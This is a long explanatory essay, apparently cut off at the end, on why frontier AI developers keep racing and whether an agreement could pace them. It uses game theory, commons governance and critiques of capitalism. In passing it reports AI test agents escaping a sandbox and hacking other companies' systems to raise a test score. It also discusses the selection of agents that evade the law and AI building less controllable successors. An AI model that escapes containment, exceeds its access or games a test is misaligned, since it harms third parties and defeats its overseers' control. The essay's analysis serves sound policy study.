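# Why AI developers keep racing, and whether agreement can change it

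## The AI race and the two explanations of it

The AI race is the competition among companies and governments to be the first to build the most capable artificial intelligence. They are competing to build frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The term also covers the companies that build these systems. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible, and giving up some safety to do so, because rivals may otherwise get ahead. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

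Many people who build frontier AI call the pace of development dangerous but keep building it. One explanation is that they are in a tragedy of the commons, in which each party gains by overusing something shared, and all end up worse off than if all had held back. If so, an agreement could end the race. The other explanation is that market competition and rivalry between states produce the race, regardless of who leads the companies, and will sustain it until a disaster.

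### Who races, and for what

The main US competitors are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Their Chinese rivals, often backed by the state, include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax as well as older technology firms such as Alibaba and Baidu. Both governments have made leadership in AI a national aim, and China's aims to lead the world by 2030. In July 2025 the US government published an action plan titled "Winning the AI Race". The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* criticises this framing for treating innovation as a zero-sum game. Vashistha (2026) points out in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that other countries have little say in how the two powers build, test and govern the technology.

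Part of the prize is commercial. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on the story investors tell about AI. Another part is military and strategic, as American companies and officials fear that China will take the lead if they slow down alone. A third part comes from AI systems' ability to help build other AI systems. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. If AI systems come to build more capable successors, which then do the same (recursive self-improvement), a lead of a few months might widen instead of closing. That prospect raises the first-mover advantage, the extra gain for whoever develops a technology first.

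### The concern inside the companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

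A week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They write that their employers may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The letter says that buying time might become necessary, but that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they do not ask for a stop or a pause.

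The letter had 1,171 signatures a day after it appeared and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the software developer Simon Willison's weblog. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has since proposed steps towards an agreed slowdown, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. So senior people who can influence the pace share the worry. OpenAI and Anthropic responded warmly as companies, but were vaguer than the letter. OpenAI's statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, puts the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement" and that Meta declined to comment.

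Signing a letter is easy, and a company that endorses a request for government action has not bound itself to anything. (OpenAI even helped to shape the letter's wording, according to Axios.) Still, it is hard to see why so many senior people would warn of a risk from their employers' own product if they did not believe in it, so the letter is good evidence of shared concern among American developers. A larger limitation is that it provides almost no evidence about what Chinese developers think. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* lists seven companies whose staff signed, and none of them is Chinese.

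### Hardin's pasture and the margin of safety

The American ecologist Garrett Hardin made the idea of a tragedy of the commons famous. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) imagines a pasture open to all, where each herdsman keeps as many cattle as he can. For centuries, war, poaching and disease keep the numbers of people and animals below what the land can carry, so the pasture survives. Once those checks disappear, the same behaviour ruins it.

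In an invented example, ten herdsmen share a pasture. Each extra cow is worth 1 to its owner but does damage worth 2 to the grass, which the ten bear equally at 0.2 each. Adding a cow therefore leaves its owner 0.8 better off, however many the others add, so all ten add one. Each then gains 1 but bears 2 in damage, and ends up 1 worse off than if nobody had added a cow. A herdsman who foresaw this and held back alone would have done worse still, because he would have borne 1.8 in damage from the other nine cows and gained nothing.

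In the AI case, the best candidate for the shared resource is a common margin of safety, meaning the slack between what AI systems can do and what people can understand, contain and defend against. Chips and data don't qualify because companies buy and own them. A developer that advances capabilities uses up some of that slack. It keeps the revenue and the competitive position, while the added risk falls on everyone, including its rivals. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worries in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that "margins for error will become increasingly small" under international competition.

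The analogy is imperfect in two ways that matter later. Herdsmen can see the grass thinning and count one another's cows, but nobody can measure the margin of safety, and reasonable people disagree about how much of it is left. Also, no herdsman expects to win the pasture by grazing it fastest, but some AI developers and officials do expect something like that.

### Two games that look alike

Game theorists describe the problem more precisely as a game between two companies, A and B, each of which can pace or race. Each cell of the tables below lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better. The numbers are illustrative, and only their ranking matters for most of what follows.

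In a prisoner's dilemma each player does better by defecting (here, racing) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. So A races whatever B does. B reasons the same way, and they get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by pacing. That outcome is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, and it is the only one in the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the game, which is older than its name, to an experiment in early 1950 in which two colleagues of the mathematicians Flood and Dresher played it a hundred times in a row.

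Now let the 3s and the 4s change places. The result is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other does, and defects only from fear that the other will:

| Assurance game | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does best to pace if B paces, but still does best to race if B races. There are two equilibria, everyone pacing and everyone racing, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. With these payoffs, A should pace if it thinks B is more likely than not to pace.

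Suppose A promises to pace. In the assurance game, if B believes the promise, B's best reply is to pace, and A then does best by keeping its word. In the prisoner's dilemma, even if B trusts A completely, B gets 4 by racing and only 3 by pacing, and A would gain just as much by breaking the promise. The payoffs have to change first. A penalty of 2 on any company that races would be enough, because racing would then bring 2 against a pacing rival and 0 against a racing one, and pacing would be better in both cases. Repetition can also help, since players who will meet again can punish a defection, but only if they care about later rounds, expect the game to go on and can see what the others did.

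Even in the assurance game, a promise alone is weaker evidence of intent than it seems. The economist Joseph Farrell proposed that a player should believe a promise if the speaker would want to keep it once it was believed. *Language and Coordination Games* (Lo 2007) recounts Robert Aumann's objection that the speaker must also have no reason to make the promise falsely. In the table above, a company that secretly means to race does have a reason to promise to pace, because it gets 3 if its rival paces and 2 if its rival races.

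Experimental results fall between the two positions. *Coordination with Communication under Oath* cites a 1992 study in which one player could send the other a message before a stag hunt, and 65% of the outcomes were efficient. Duffy and Feltovich, in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, compared receiving a message with seeing the other player's previous move. Messages worked better when the payoffs made them credible, and observation worked better when the payoffs gave the sender a reason to lie. People are also somewhat more honest than the theory requires; Farrell and Rabin conclude that some tell the truth despite incentives to lie.

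So it matters a good deal which game the AI developers are in, and the usual descriptions of the race don't settle it. The games differ in whether a company would still race if it were sure that the others would not. Axios calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma because any company or country that slows alone risks defeat, but the player who slows alone gets the lowest payoff in both tables. *Who will put on the brakes first?*, a column in the newspaper Financial Express, switches from one game to the other within a few paragraphs, first describing companies that would like to be cautious together and then companies with an incentive to keep running regardless. Among the letter's signatories, the OpenAI researcher Shantanu Jain comes closest to describing a real prisoner's dilemma. He writes that by default it is in the interest of individual companies and countries to "push the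 accelerator all the way down", even if humanity would gain from a slower arrival. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder now at the company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. That is a good reason to sign only if the developers are in an assurance game.

### What produces the payoffs, and who can change them

The dispute over the race mixes two questions. The first is why racing brings a payoff of 4 rather than 2. The answer might be investors, fear of a rival state, the ambitions of a few founders, or some mixture. The second is whether the players can change the payoffs before a disaster. Answering one question does not settle the other. For example, someone may think that capital markets drive the race but that one statute would slow it. Someone else may think that distrust alone drives it but that nobody will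 overcome the distrust in time.

The word "structural" is ambiguous in the same way. A structural explanation attributes actors' conduct to their positions, as competing firms or rival states, and predicts that other people in those positions would act the same way. Applied to AI, the weak form of the claim is that replacing the companies' leaders would change nothing, while the strong form is a forecast that no effective agreement can be reached before a catastrophe.

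Hardin himself gives an argument for the weak claim in his encyclopedia article for Econlib, *The Tragedy of the Commons*. He writes that a single "nonangel" is enough to spoil a commons. The nonangel gains an advantage by taking more than his share, and the angels see that they are losing out and begin to do the same. In terms of the tables, the angels have the payoffs of the assurance game and the nonangel has those of the prisoner's dilemma. He races whatever they do, and their best reply is to race too, so replacing one angel with another would not change the outcome.

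But if every player has assurance payoffs, the structure permits two outcomes, and trust between particular people can decide between them. The weak claim is therefore secure only if everyone, or at least one competitor the rest cannot ignore, has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. American developers often describe China as such a competitor, but whether it is one is an empirical question.

The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI able to match people across most intellectual work), states the strong claim most boldly. It places Washington and Beijing in a "suicide region" where both know that the technology is unsafe but are even more afraid that the other will get it first, so each has a reason to launch an unfinished system. This conclusion depends on an enormous first-mover advantage. If an unsafe system would also ruin the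 state that launched it, racing alone is no longer worth 4, and the game may become an assurance game once both sides see the danger in the same way.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) makes a more systematic case. It defines a "structural tragedy" by five conditions: there are several independent actors, each actor's choices harm the others, each does better by defecting whatever the others do, all would still prefer joint restraint, and enforcement is difficult. Dasdan finds all five in AI development and concludes that coordination is harder for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. His evidence includes the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on governing such weapons.

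This is a preliminary paper by a single author, who wrote it with AI assistance, and its conclusion depends heavily on its premises. The third condition assumes a prisoner's dilemma, so the framework does not apply if the game is an assurance game. The fifth assumes that enforcement is difficult, which is most of what a defender of the strong claim has to prove. Two armies at war are also the least likely rivals to restrain themselves. A problem that is "harder than nuclear weapons" is not necessarily "impossible in time". The payoffs alone cannot show that a catastrophe will arrive before an agreement does, because a payoff table contains no dates.

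One can hold the weak claim and reject the strong one, as Hardin did about the commons in general. His herdsmen overgraze because of their situation, not their characters, yet in 1968 he proposed a remedy, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", as when people who might each like to rob a bank pass a law against it. Hardin (1998) wrote in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* that his most serious mistake had been to leave out the word "unmanaged". He held that ruin is inevitable on an unmanaged commons, but that a managed one may work or fail depending on the details. He also noted that nations were by then limiting their own fishermen's freedom of the seas.

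A commons problem can thus have structural causes and still be reversible. Hardin's bank robbers are subject to an authority above them, but the competitors in AI are only partly so. Washington could impose the same rules on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and then none of them would fall behind the others by being cautious. No government has that power over both Washington and Beijing, and the government that the letter's signatories are appealing to has itself set out to win the race.

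## The case that the race can be undone by agreement

Hardin thought that people would ruin an unmanaged commons unless they agreed to coerce one another. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied how people had actually used shared irrigation canals, mountain pastures, fisheries and groundwater basins. Many users, though not all, had made rules and enforced them on each other, in some places for centuries. Ostrom (2000), in *Reformulating the Commons*, repeats that some communities govern a resource well for long periods while others let it degrade. The successes show that the tragedy is not inevitable, and one can ask what they had in common.

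Ostrom found eight "design principles", and three of them matter most here. The first is clear membership, so that everyone knows who may use the resource. Otherwise outsiders take whatever the members save. The second is monitoring by users or by people who answer to them. The third is graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated offences. The other five are rules that fit local conditions, a say for users in changing the rules, cheap ways to settle disputes, a government that lets users organise, and, in larger systems, several layers of organisation.

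Monitoring and sanctions help people keep a conditional promise to follow the rules as long as most others do. When farmers take turns drawing water, the next in line waits nearby and sees whether the current one stops on time. If he does, the waiting farmer learns that he can safely keep complying. A small fine is enough for a first offence, since most offenders are reliable people who gave in to temptation once. These users behave like players in an assurance game, who prefer to cooperate if they expect the others to.

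### How Los Angeles stopped a pumping race

The groundwater under Los Angeles is the closest of Ostrom's cases to the AI race. In the first half of the twentieth century, California law tied many water rights to how much a user had already pumped, and nobody knew how much the basins could supply. Lawyers advised their clients to pump what they needed and defend it in court later. A rival could take any water that a company left in the ground. Near the coast, falling water levels also let in seawater, which could destroy a whole basin.

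In the inland Raymond Basin, the city of Pasadena pumped as much water as the other 30 users combined. For some years it added floodwater to the basin at its own expense, and the others pumped out some of that water. By the 1930s Pasadena was no longer willing to act alone. It tried to negotiate a joint cut, failed, and sued the others in 1937. A court-appointed referee reported that users were taking 29,400 acre-feet a year from a basin that could safely yield 21,900. (An acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot.) Nobody could predict whom a judge would favour, so 30 of the 32 parties settled within six months, and all of them cut their pumping by the same proportion.

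Agreement was harder to reach in the West Basin, on the coast. It had about 500 users and no dominant one, although 19 of them pumped some 85% of the water. The referee recommended cutting pumping from 90,000 acre-feet to 30,000, which even supporters of a joint cut thought impossible. The users' negotiators proposed a smaller cut and wrote a contract that would take effect only once holders of 80% of the rights had signed, so no signatory risked cutting back alone. The contract reached that threshold in 1954, and water levels began to rise except under the city of Hawthorne, which had refused to sign and was pumping more than before. The agreement held without Hawthorne for seven years. Then a court made the cuts binding on everyone, and Hawthorne appealed and lost.

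Every year, a neutral official called the watermaster published how much water each user had pumped. When the Moneta Water Company kept taking more than its share, the watermaster devoted several pages of an annual report to the overuse, and the company soon complied.

Ostrom rightly stresses that the users wrote these terms themselves, but they did so during a lawsuit, and only the court could stop Hawthorne. The case is good evidence that competitors can design their own limits, but much weaker evidence that they can do so without the backing of an authority.

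### What makes cooperation between AI companies easier

In 2019 three researchers at OpenAI asked what would make restraint rational for AI companies. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, count a company as cooperating if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety, and as defecting if it lets that slip. Suppose a company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p. It should then cooperate if

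p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is its payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone, and d if both defect. In the assurance game of the previous section, a is 4, b is 1, c is 3 and d is 2, so the company should cooperate if p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, a and c change places. The left side becomes 1 + 2p and the right side 2 + 2p, so no amount of trust is enough.

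The formula yields five factors that favour cooperation. The table uses invented payoff changes to show how each would work in the assurance game.

| Factor | Meaning | Example | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the other to cooperate | p rises | above 1/2 |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more | a rises from 4 to 5 | above 1/3 |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | b rises from 1 to 1.5 | above 1/3 |
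| Low advantage | Defecting alone gains less | c falls from 3 to 2 | above 1/3 |
| Shared downside | Mutual defection is worse for both | d falls from 2 to 1.5 | above 1/3 |

Several familiar policies act on these factors. Fines and liability reduce the advantage of defecting alone. Joint safety research lowers exposure because a cautious company no longer has to fund all the research itself. Customers who pay more for safe products raise the shared upside, and companies build trust by being open about what they are doing. A frightening accident makes companies see a larger shared downside, provided that they all conclude it could have happened to them. The factors also reinforce one another. If company A visibly trusts company B more, B has more reason to trust A, and distrust grows in the same way.

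Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe products expensive for the firms that sell them. They also compare self-regulation in the chemical industry and in US nuclear power. The nuclear scheme has a better reputation, perhaps because a government regulator backs it and can impose penalties, much as the court did in Los Angeles.

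The paper's analysis assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, though it acknowledges that there may not be one. According to the paper, cooperation is likely to be harder when the leaders are close together, and when progress is so fast that the companies are in effect interacting only once. Both conditions look worse in 2026 than in 2019. The kind of cooperation it describes also leaves companies free to compete as hard as they like on research. Pacing requires more than this, because it limits the speed of the research itself.

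### Amodei's three steps

The most developed proposal for pacing comes from the head of a company in the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) says that a slowdown made little sense when people first called for one in 2023, because nobody could say what they would do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so Amodei thinks even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

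Two developments changed Amodei's mind about the urgency. The first is that AI systems have been speeding up AI research since roughly the summer of 2026, which could outpace anyone's ability to control the results. The second is the attack on Hugging Face in July. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) asks whether a global agreement is needed to stop agents escaping from a badly configured test environment. If that incident were the only concern, better containment might well be enough. It is harder to rely on containment when AI is speeding up AI research, because it has to keep working against systems that improve faster than the people who design it.

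Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
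3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, the essay sets out four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.

The evaluators are presented first because, as with Ostrom's pumpers, nobody can keep a conditional promise without knowing what the others are doing. Il Foglio adds that the first step is credible because Anthropic must spend money and give up confidentiality to take it, whereas the other two steps are demands on rivals and states.

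The plan builds on an older idea that Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as capability. He explains how this works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says that customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, which is worth something, but he has every reason to think well of the strategy.

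### Whether the United States and China are hunting a stag

The third step looks hopeless if Washington and Beijing are in a prisoner's dilemma. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that they are instead in a stag hunt, or assurance game. The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story, in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone.

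Babic and Wong, who teach at the University of Hong Kong, argue that countries can share the benefits of AI, whereas in a race whatever one side takes the other loses. One country's use of an AI model does not use it up, and anyone can run the openly released models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The "stag", the prize that requires cooperation, is partly commercial gain for both countries and partly the avoidance of shared mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other. Babic and Wong want international institutions that can monitor agreements and settle disputes, with support from medium-sized powers.

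This shows that both countries would gain from cooperating, but that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. Sharing software doesn't settle whether each side prefers joint restraint to winning alone, because a military lead is valuable when the other side lacks it. The better argument for the stag hunt is that an unsafe system could ruin whoever launches it, which also weakens the Lowy Institute's "suicide region". So each side's preference depends partly on what its leaders believe about the risk, and those beliefs can change.

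In September, neither the US nor China sounded willing to cooperate on a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected the idea with the words "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back. The two governments did agree that month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. That is a much smaller step, but it is the kind of mistake-avoidance that Babic and Wong have in mind.

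### Which of Ostrom's conditions the industry meets

Membership is the condition the industry comes closest to meeting. Alberto thinks two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now dominate the frontier, and an agreement can start with the biggest users, as the West Basin's did. Newcomers are harder to bind. In Los Angeles, a new pumper had to buy water rights, and the courts stopped those who didn't. Nobody can yet impose a similar requirement on a new AI company. Amodei proposes a law covering every American frontier company. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him calling this the most effective method, because it also binds companies that would not volunteer.

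American law is an obstacle to a pacing agreement. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a legal analysis of October 2026, a court could treat such an agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output, and existing exemptions give only partial protection. Amodei wants a waiver. The American Conservative objects that this would create a cartel, with rules that only large, established companies could afford to follow. That objection has force, since the companies would profit from keeping newcomers out whether or not the danger from AI is real. However, Askell and colleagues point out that competition law protects price wars because customers gain from them, while the public gains nothing from a race to cut safety. The risk of a cartel is therefore a good reason to let a government set the limits rather than to abandon them.

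**Monitoring.** The gap between AI and groundwater is wider here. The New Indian Express points out that arms-control treaties capped missiles, which satellites can count, but that a data centre training its own successor looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes. The pumpers also didn't know at first who was taking how much water, and the West Basin's referee needed years to find out. But water can be measured once someone is allowed to look. For AI, the proposed substitute for measurement is to rely on people inside the developers.

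So far the substitute is imperfect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that companies are giving evaluators less access than promised, to protect their intellectual property. The American Conservative doubts the evaluators' independence, noting that Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Inspectors can still be independent when the people they oversee pay them. Water users covered two-thirds of the watermaster's budget, but a court appointed him, and no AI company's inspectors have that kind of backing.

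The AI industry has no agreed penalties. Publicity was enough of a penalty for Moneta, and a company that depends on recruits and customers may fear it too. The deeper problem is that graduated sanctions work only if the group survives the first offence. Ostrom describes an exception in the Japanese village of Shiwa, where during a severe drought a single farmer who broke the dikes could do so much harm that all the men patrolled together every night, watching one another. If one reckless training run could cause a catastrophe, AI is more like Shiwa than like Los Angeles. A defender of agreement can reply that penalties should apply much earlier, to a late incident report or a refused inspection, when the offence is still harmless. That is sensible, but someone would need the power to impose those penalties.

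Within the United States, a statute could bind holdouts as the court bound Hawthorne, but nothing comparable exists between Washington and Beijing. The best reply is that the West Basin agreement worked for seven years without Hawthorne, because the others were still better off than if they had all kept pumping as before. The comparison fails if the first-mover advantage in AI is very large, because Hawthorne saved at least $100,000 by refusing to sign but had no prospect of taking over the basin.

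### Does the race to the top speed up the race?

A company has to be near the front to set an example, and getting there means building more capable systems. thezvi objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in order to race to the top, and is inducing its rivals to do both. He thinks Anthropic's "top" is woefully inadequate, so the world gets faster AI development with too little added safety. A company in second place could also get others to raise their safety standards.

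Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company and still works to some extent from behind, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In defence, he argues that several companies can build powerful AI anyway, so the leaders' behaviour matters a great deal, and that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

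Whether the bargain was worth it depends on how fast the others would have gone without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. Competition for recruits seems likely to spread some safety practices better than others. A company that loses recruits over its safety testing can copy the testing and keep its speed, but one that loses them to a slower rival would have to slow down too, giving up the lead it is competing for. Amodei's turn to legislation suggests that he sees this limit. thezvi quotes him as saying that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". The race to the top may still help by getting more companies used to admitting inspectors, which a binding agreement would rely on.

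### What should happen if this view is right

If the companies mostly fear being the only ones to hold back, restraint should spread once rivals can see it. It did spread among groundwater users in Los Angeles, although not at first. When the West Basin's users cut their pumping, groundwater began to flow towards the neighbouring Central Basin, which benefited users there who were still pumping hard. But the Central Basin's users were also watching how the settlements worked, and their neighbours kept pressing them. They went to court in 1962 and had their own settlement in force within four years, for about $450,000, compared with sixteen years and roughly $3 million for the West Basin's.

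The first responses to Amodei's essay fit the prediction in part. Within hours, Altman said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. Musk wrote "Dario is right", which endorses no particular policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. So the step that spread, admitting evaluators, costs money and reduces secrecy but does not slow development much.

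A harder test would be for a company to slow its own research at a real commercial cost, with outsiders confirming the slowdown. If this view is right, its main rivals should slow down too, and the better they can check, the sooner they should do it. If they overtake it instead, the companies were probably in a prisoner's dilemma all along.

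## The case that capitalism drives the race

Critics of capitalism expect rivals to overtake any company that slows down, however sincere its leaders are. Competitors force a firm to keep up, cautious firms lose investment and talent, and spending commitments make a slower pace unaffordable. Any of these pressures would keep the race going even under new management, but each would need a different remedy. For example, a firm that has already committed next year's revenue would be in trouble even if all its rivals agreed to slow down.

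### Marx and the firm that cannot stand still

Karl Marx gave the classic account of how competition forces owners to reinvest their profits. In *Capital Volume One*, he describes competition as imposing "external coercive laws" that compel an owner to keep extending his capital merely to preserve it. Suppose one mill owner buys faster looms and cuts his prices. The others lose customers unless they buy the looms too. Those who do must sell more cloth to cover the cost, so prices fall again and someone starts looking for a still faster loom. An owner who stops upgrading earns less each year and has less to spend on catching up if he changes his mind. Similarly, an AI company whose model falls behind loses some of the revenue that would have paid for the next one.

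Marx insists that none of this depends on the good or ill will of the individual capitalist. His evidence includes an 1863 petition from 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons. The potters deplored the long hours children worked for them, but wrote that "it would not be possible to prevent them by any scheme of agreement", and asked for a law. The AI employees' letter of July 2026 is similar in spirit, although the potters went further by asking Parliament to bind their own firms.

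Cotton manufacturers in Blackburn agreed to shorten their mills' hours for a fixed period that ended in November 1871. The wealthier ones, who both spun and wove, used the drop in production to expand at the expense of the small employers. The small employers then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised to help pay for the campaign. The manufacturers had no court to enforce their agreement, unlike the groundwater users of Los Angeles.

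Marx also tries to explain why people carry on when they see a disaster coming. In every stock swindle, he writes, everyone knows that the crash must come, but hopes that it will hit his neighbour after he has taken his own profit. This explanation fits the ordinary harms of AI fairly well but fits a catastrophe less well, because a mill owner could ruin his workers' health without harming his own, while an AI developer might not escape the catastrophe.

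Marx picked the potters and the Blackburn mills to prove his point, and Ostrom's cases show that other agreements have lasted. The pressure Marx describes is strongest when firms sell nearly identical goods at thin margins. Frontier AI companies sell somewhat different products and have investors' money, so one that falls a few months behind may well survive. How long it survives depends on how quickly customers, staff and investors leave.

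### How cautious firms shrink

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) described a trap that works even if no owner ever changes his mind. In *Meditations on Moloch*, he imagines rats that reach an island full of food and spend their spare time making art. Once the island is crowded, the rats that give up art for foraging leave more offspring, and after some generations no artists remain, although no rat decided to abolish art. Alexander calls such situations multipolar traps, in which competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing something they value, and those who refuse die out. He names the process Moloch, after a god to whom people were said to sacrifice children.

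Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes the argument about AI. Natural selection, he writes, needs only variation, some similarity between one generation and the next, and different rates of spread. It doesn't need genes. He cites the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, which also works for companies. If no company changes its own policy, the formula is

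change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w

where z is the share of its staff that a company assigns to safety, w is the factor by which the company grows in a year, and Cov is the covariance, which is negative when safer companies grow more slowly. The averages give larger companies more weight.

The industry's average share of staff working on safety can fall even if no company cuts its own share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies start at equal size. The cautious one keeps 20% of its staff on safety and grows by 20% a year, while the fast one keeps 10% on safety and grows by 50%. Dividing the covariance, −0.75, by the average growth factor, 1.35, gives a fall of about 0.56 points in the first year, from 15% to 14.4%. After ten years the cautious company is six times its original size, but its share of the industry has dropped from half to about a tenth, and the average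 is down to 11%.

The outcome depends on the sign of the covariance. If customers and recruits prefer the safer company strongly enough for it to grow faster, the average rises under the same formula, which is what Amodei hopes for from his race to the top. Hendrycks accepts that companies have some commercial reasons to make models safer, but thinks the demand for performance outweighs them. He points to the history of the field. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later taught itself chess by playing millions of games, and nobody could inspect its reasoning in the same way. Language models then picked up abilities their developers had not planned, and within days of ChatGPT's release users had got it to explain how to build a bomb.

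This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for capability, but weaker evidence that buyers punish safety work itself, because no one was offering them an equally capable transparent system.

Hendrycks worries even more about selection among the AI systems themselves. An AI agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to get better results, and companies will copy it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives an example closer to AI research, in which AI systems help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors, and so weaken human control. Companies may find it harder to select for safe behavior than breeders did to select for docility, because a breeder can see whether a dog bites, while a company may see only that its agent met the sales target.

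Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish behaviour, and argues that niceness can win if people are only 95% selfish. In the example above, a little unselfishness would make up for a small difference between the two companies' growth rates, but not for a gap of 30 percentage points a year.

### Paying for computers before the revenue arrives

AI companies commit to paying for computing power long before they know what they will earn with it. Suppose a company has promised to pay 100 for computing next year. It expects revenue of 120 if it releases a better model on time, and 80 if it holds the model back for more testing. It owes the 100 either way, so holding the model back turns a profit of 20 into a loss of 20. The company must then borrow or sell shares just after lenders and investors have seen its growth slow.

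Such a bill can change which game the companies are playing. If it takes 1.5 off the payoff from pacing in the assurance game described earlier, whatever the rival does, mutual pacing is worth 2.5 instead of 4. That is less than the 3 for racing alone, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If it takes off 2.5, mutual pacing is worth 1.5, less than the 2 each company gets when both race. The companies then have no commercial reason to want an agreement, though the public may still need one.

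In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations interview, Martin sees this commercial pressure at work. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and AI stocks fell after their leaders endorsed a slowdown. Martin adds that AI spending is now such a large part of the American economy that if these companies made a decision that hurt their business, the whole economy would probably be affected. Politicians therefore have their own reason to dislike a slowdown.

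Share prices fell after Amodei proposed that everyone slow down together, so investors seem to have expected even a joint slowdown to cost money. But this evidence comes from only one week of trading, and companies can use computers meant for training to serve paying customers instead. How much a slowdown would hurt depends on how much of the expected revenue requires better models rather than wider use of the present ones.

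### What the investors hope to buy

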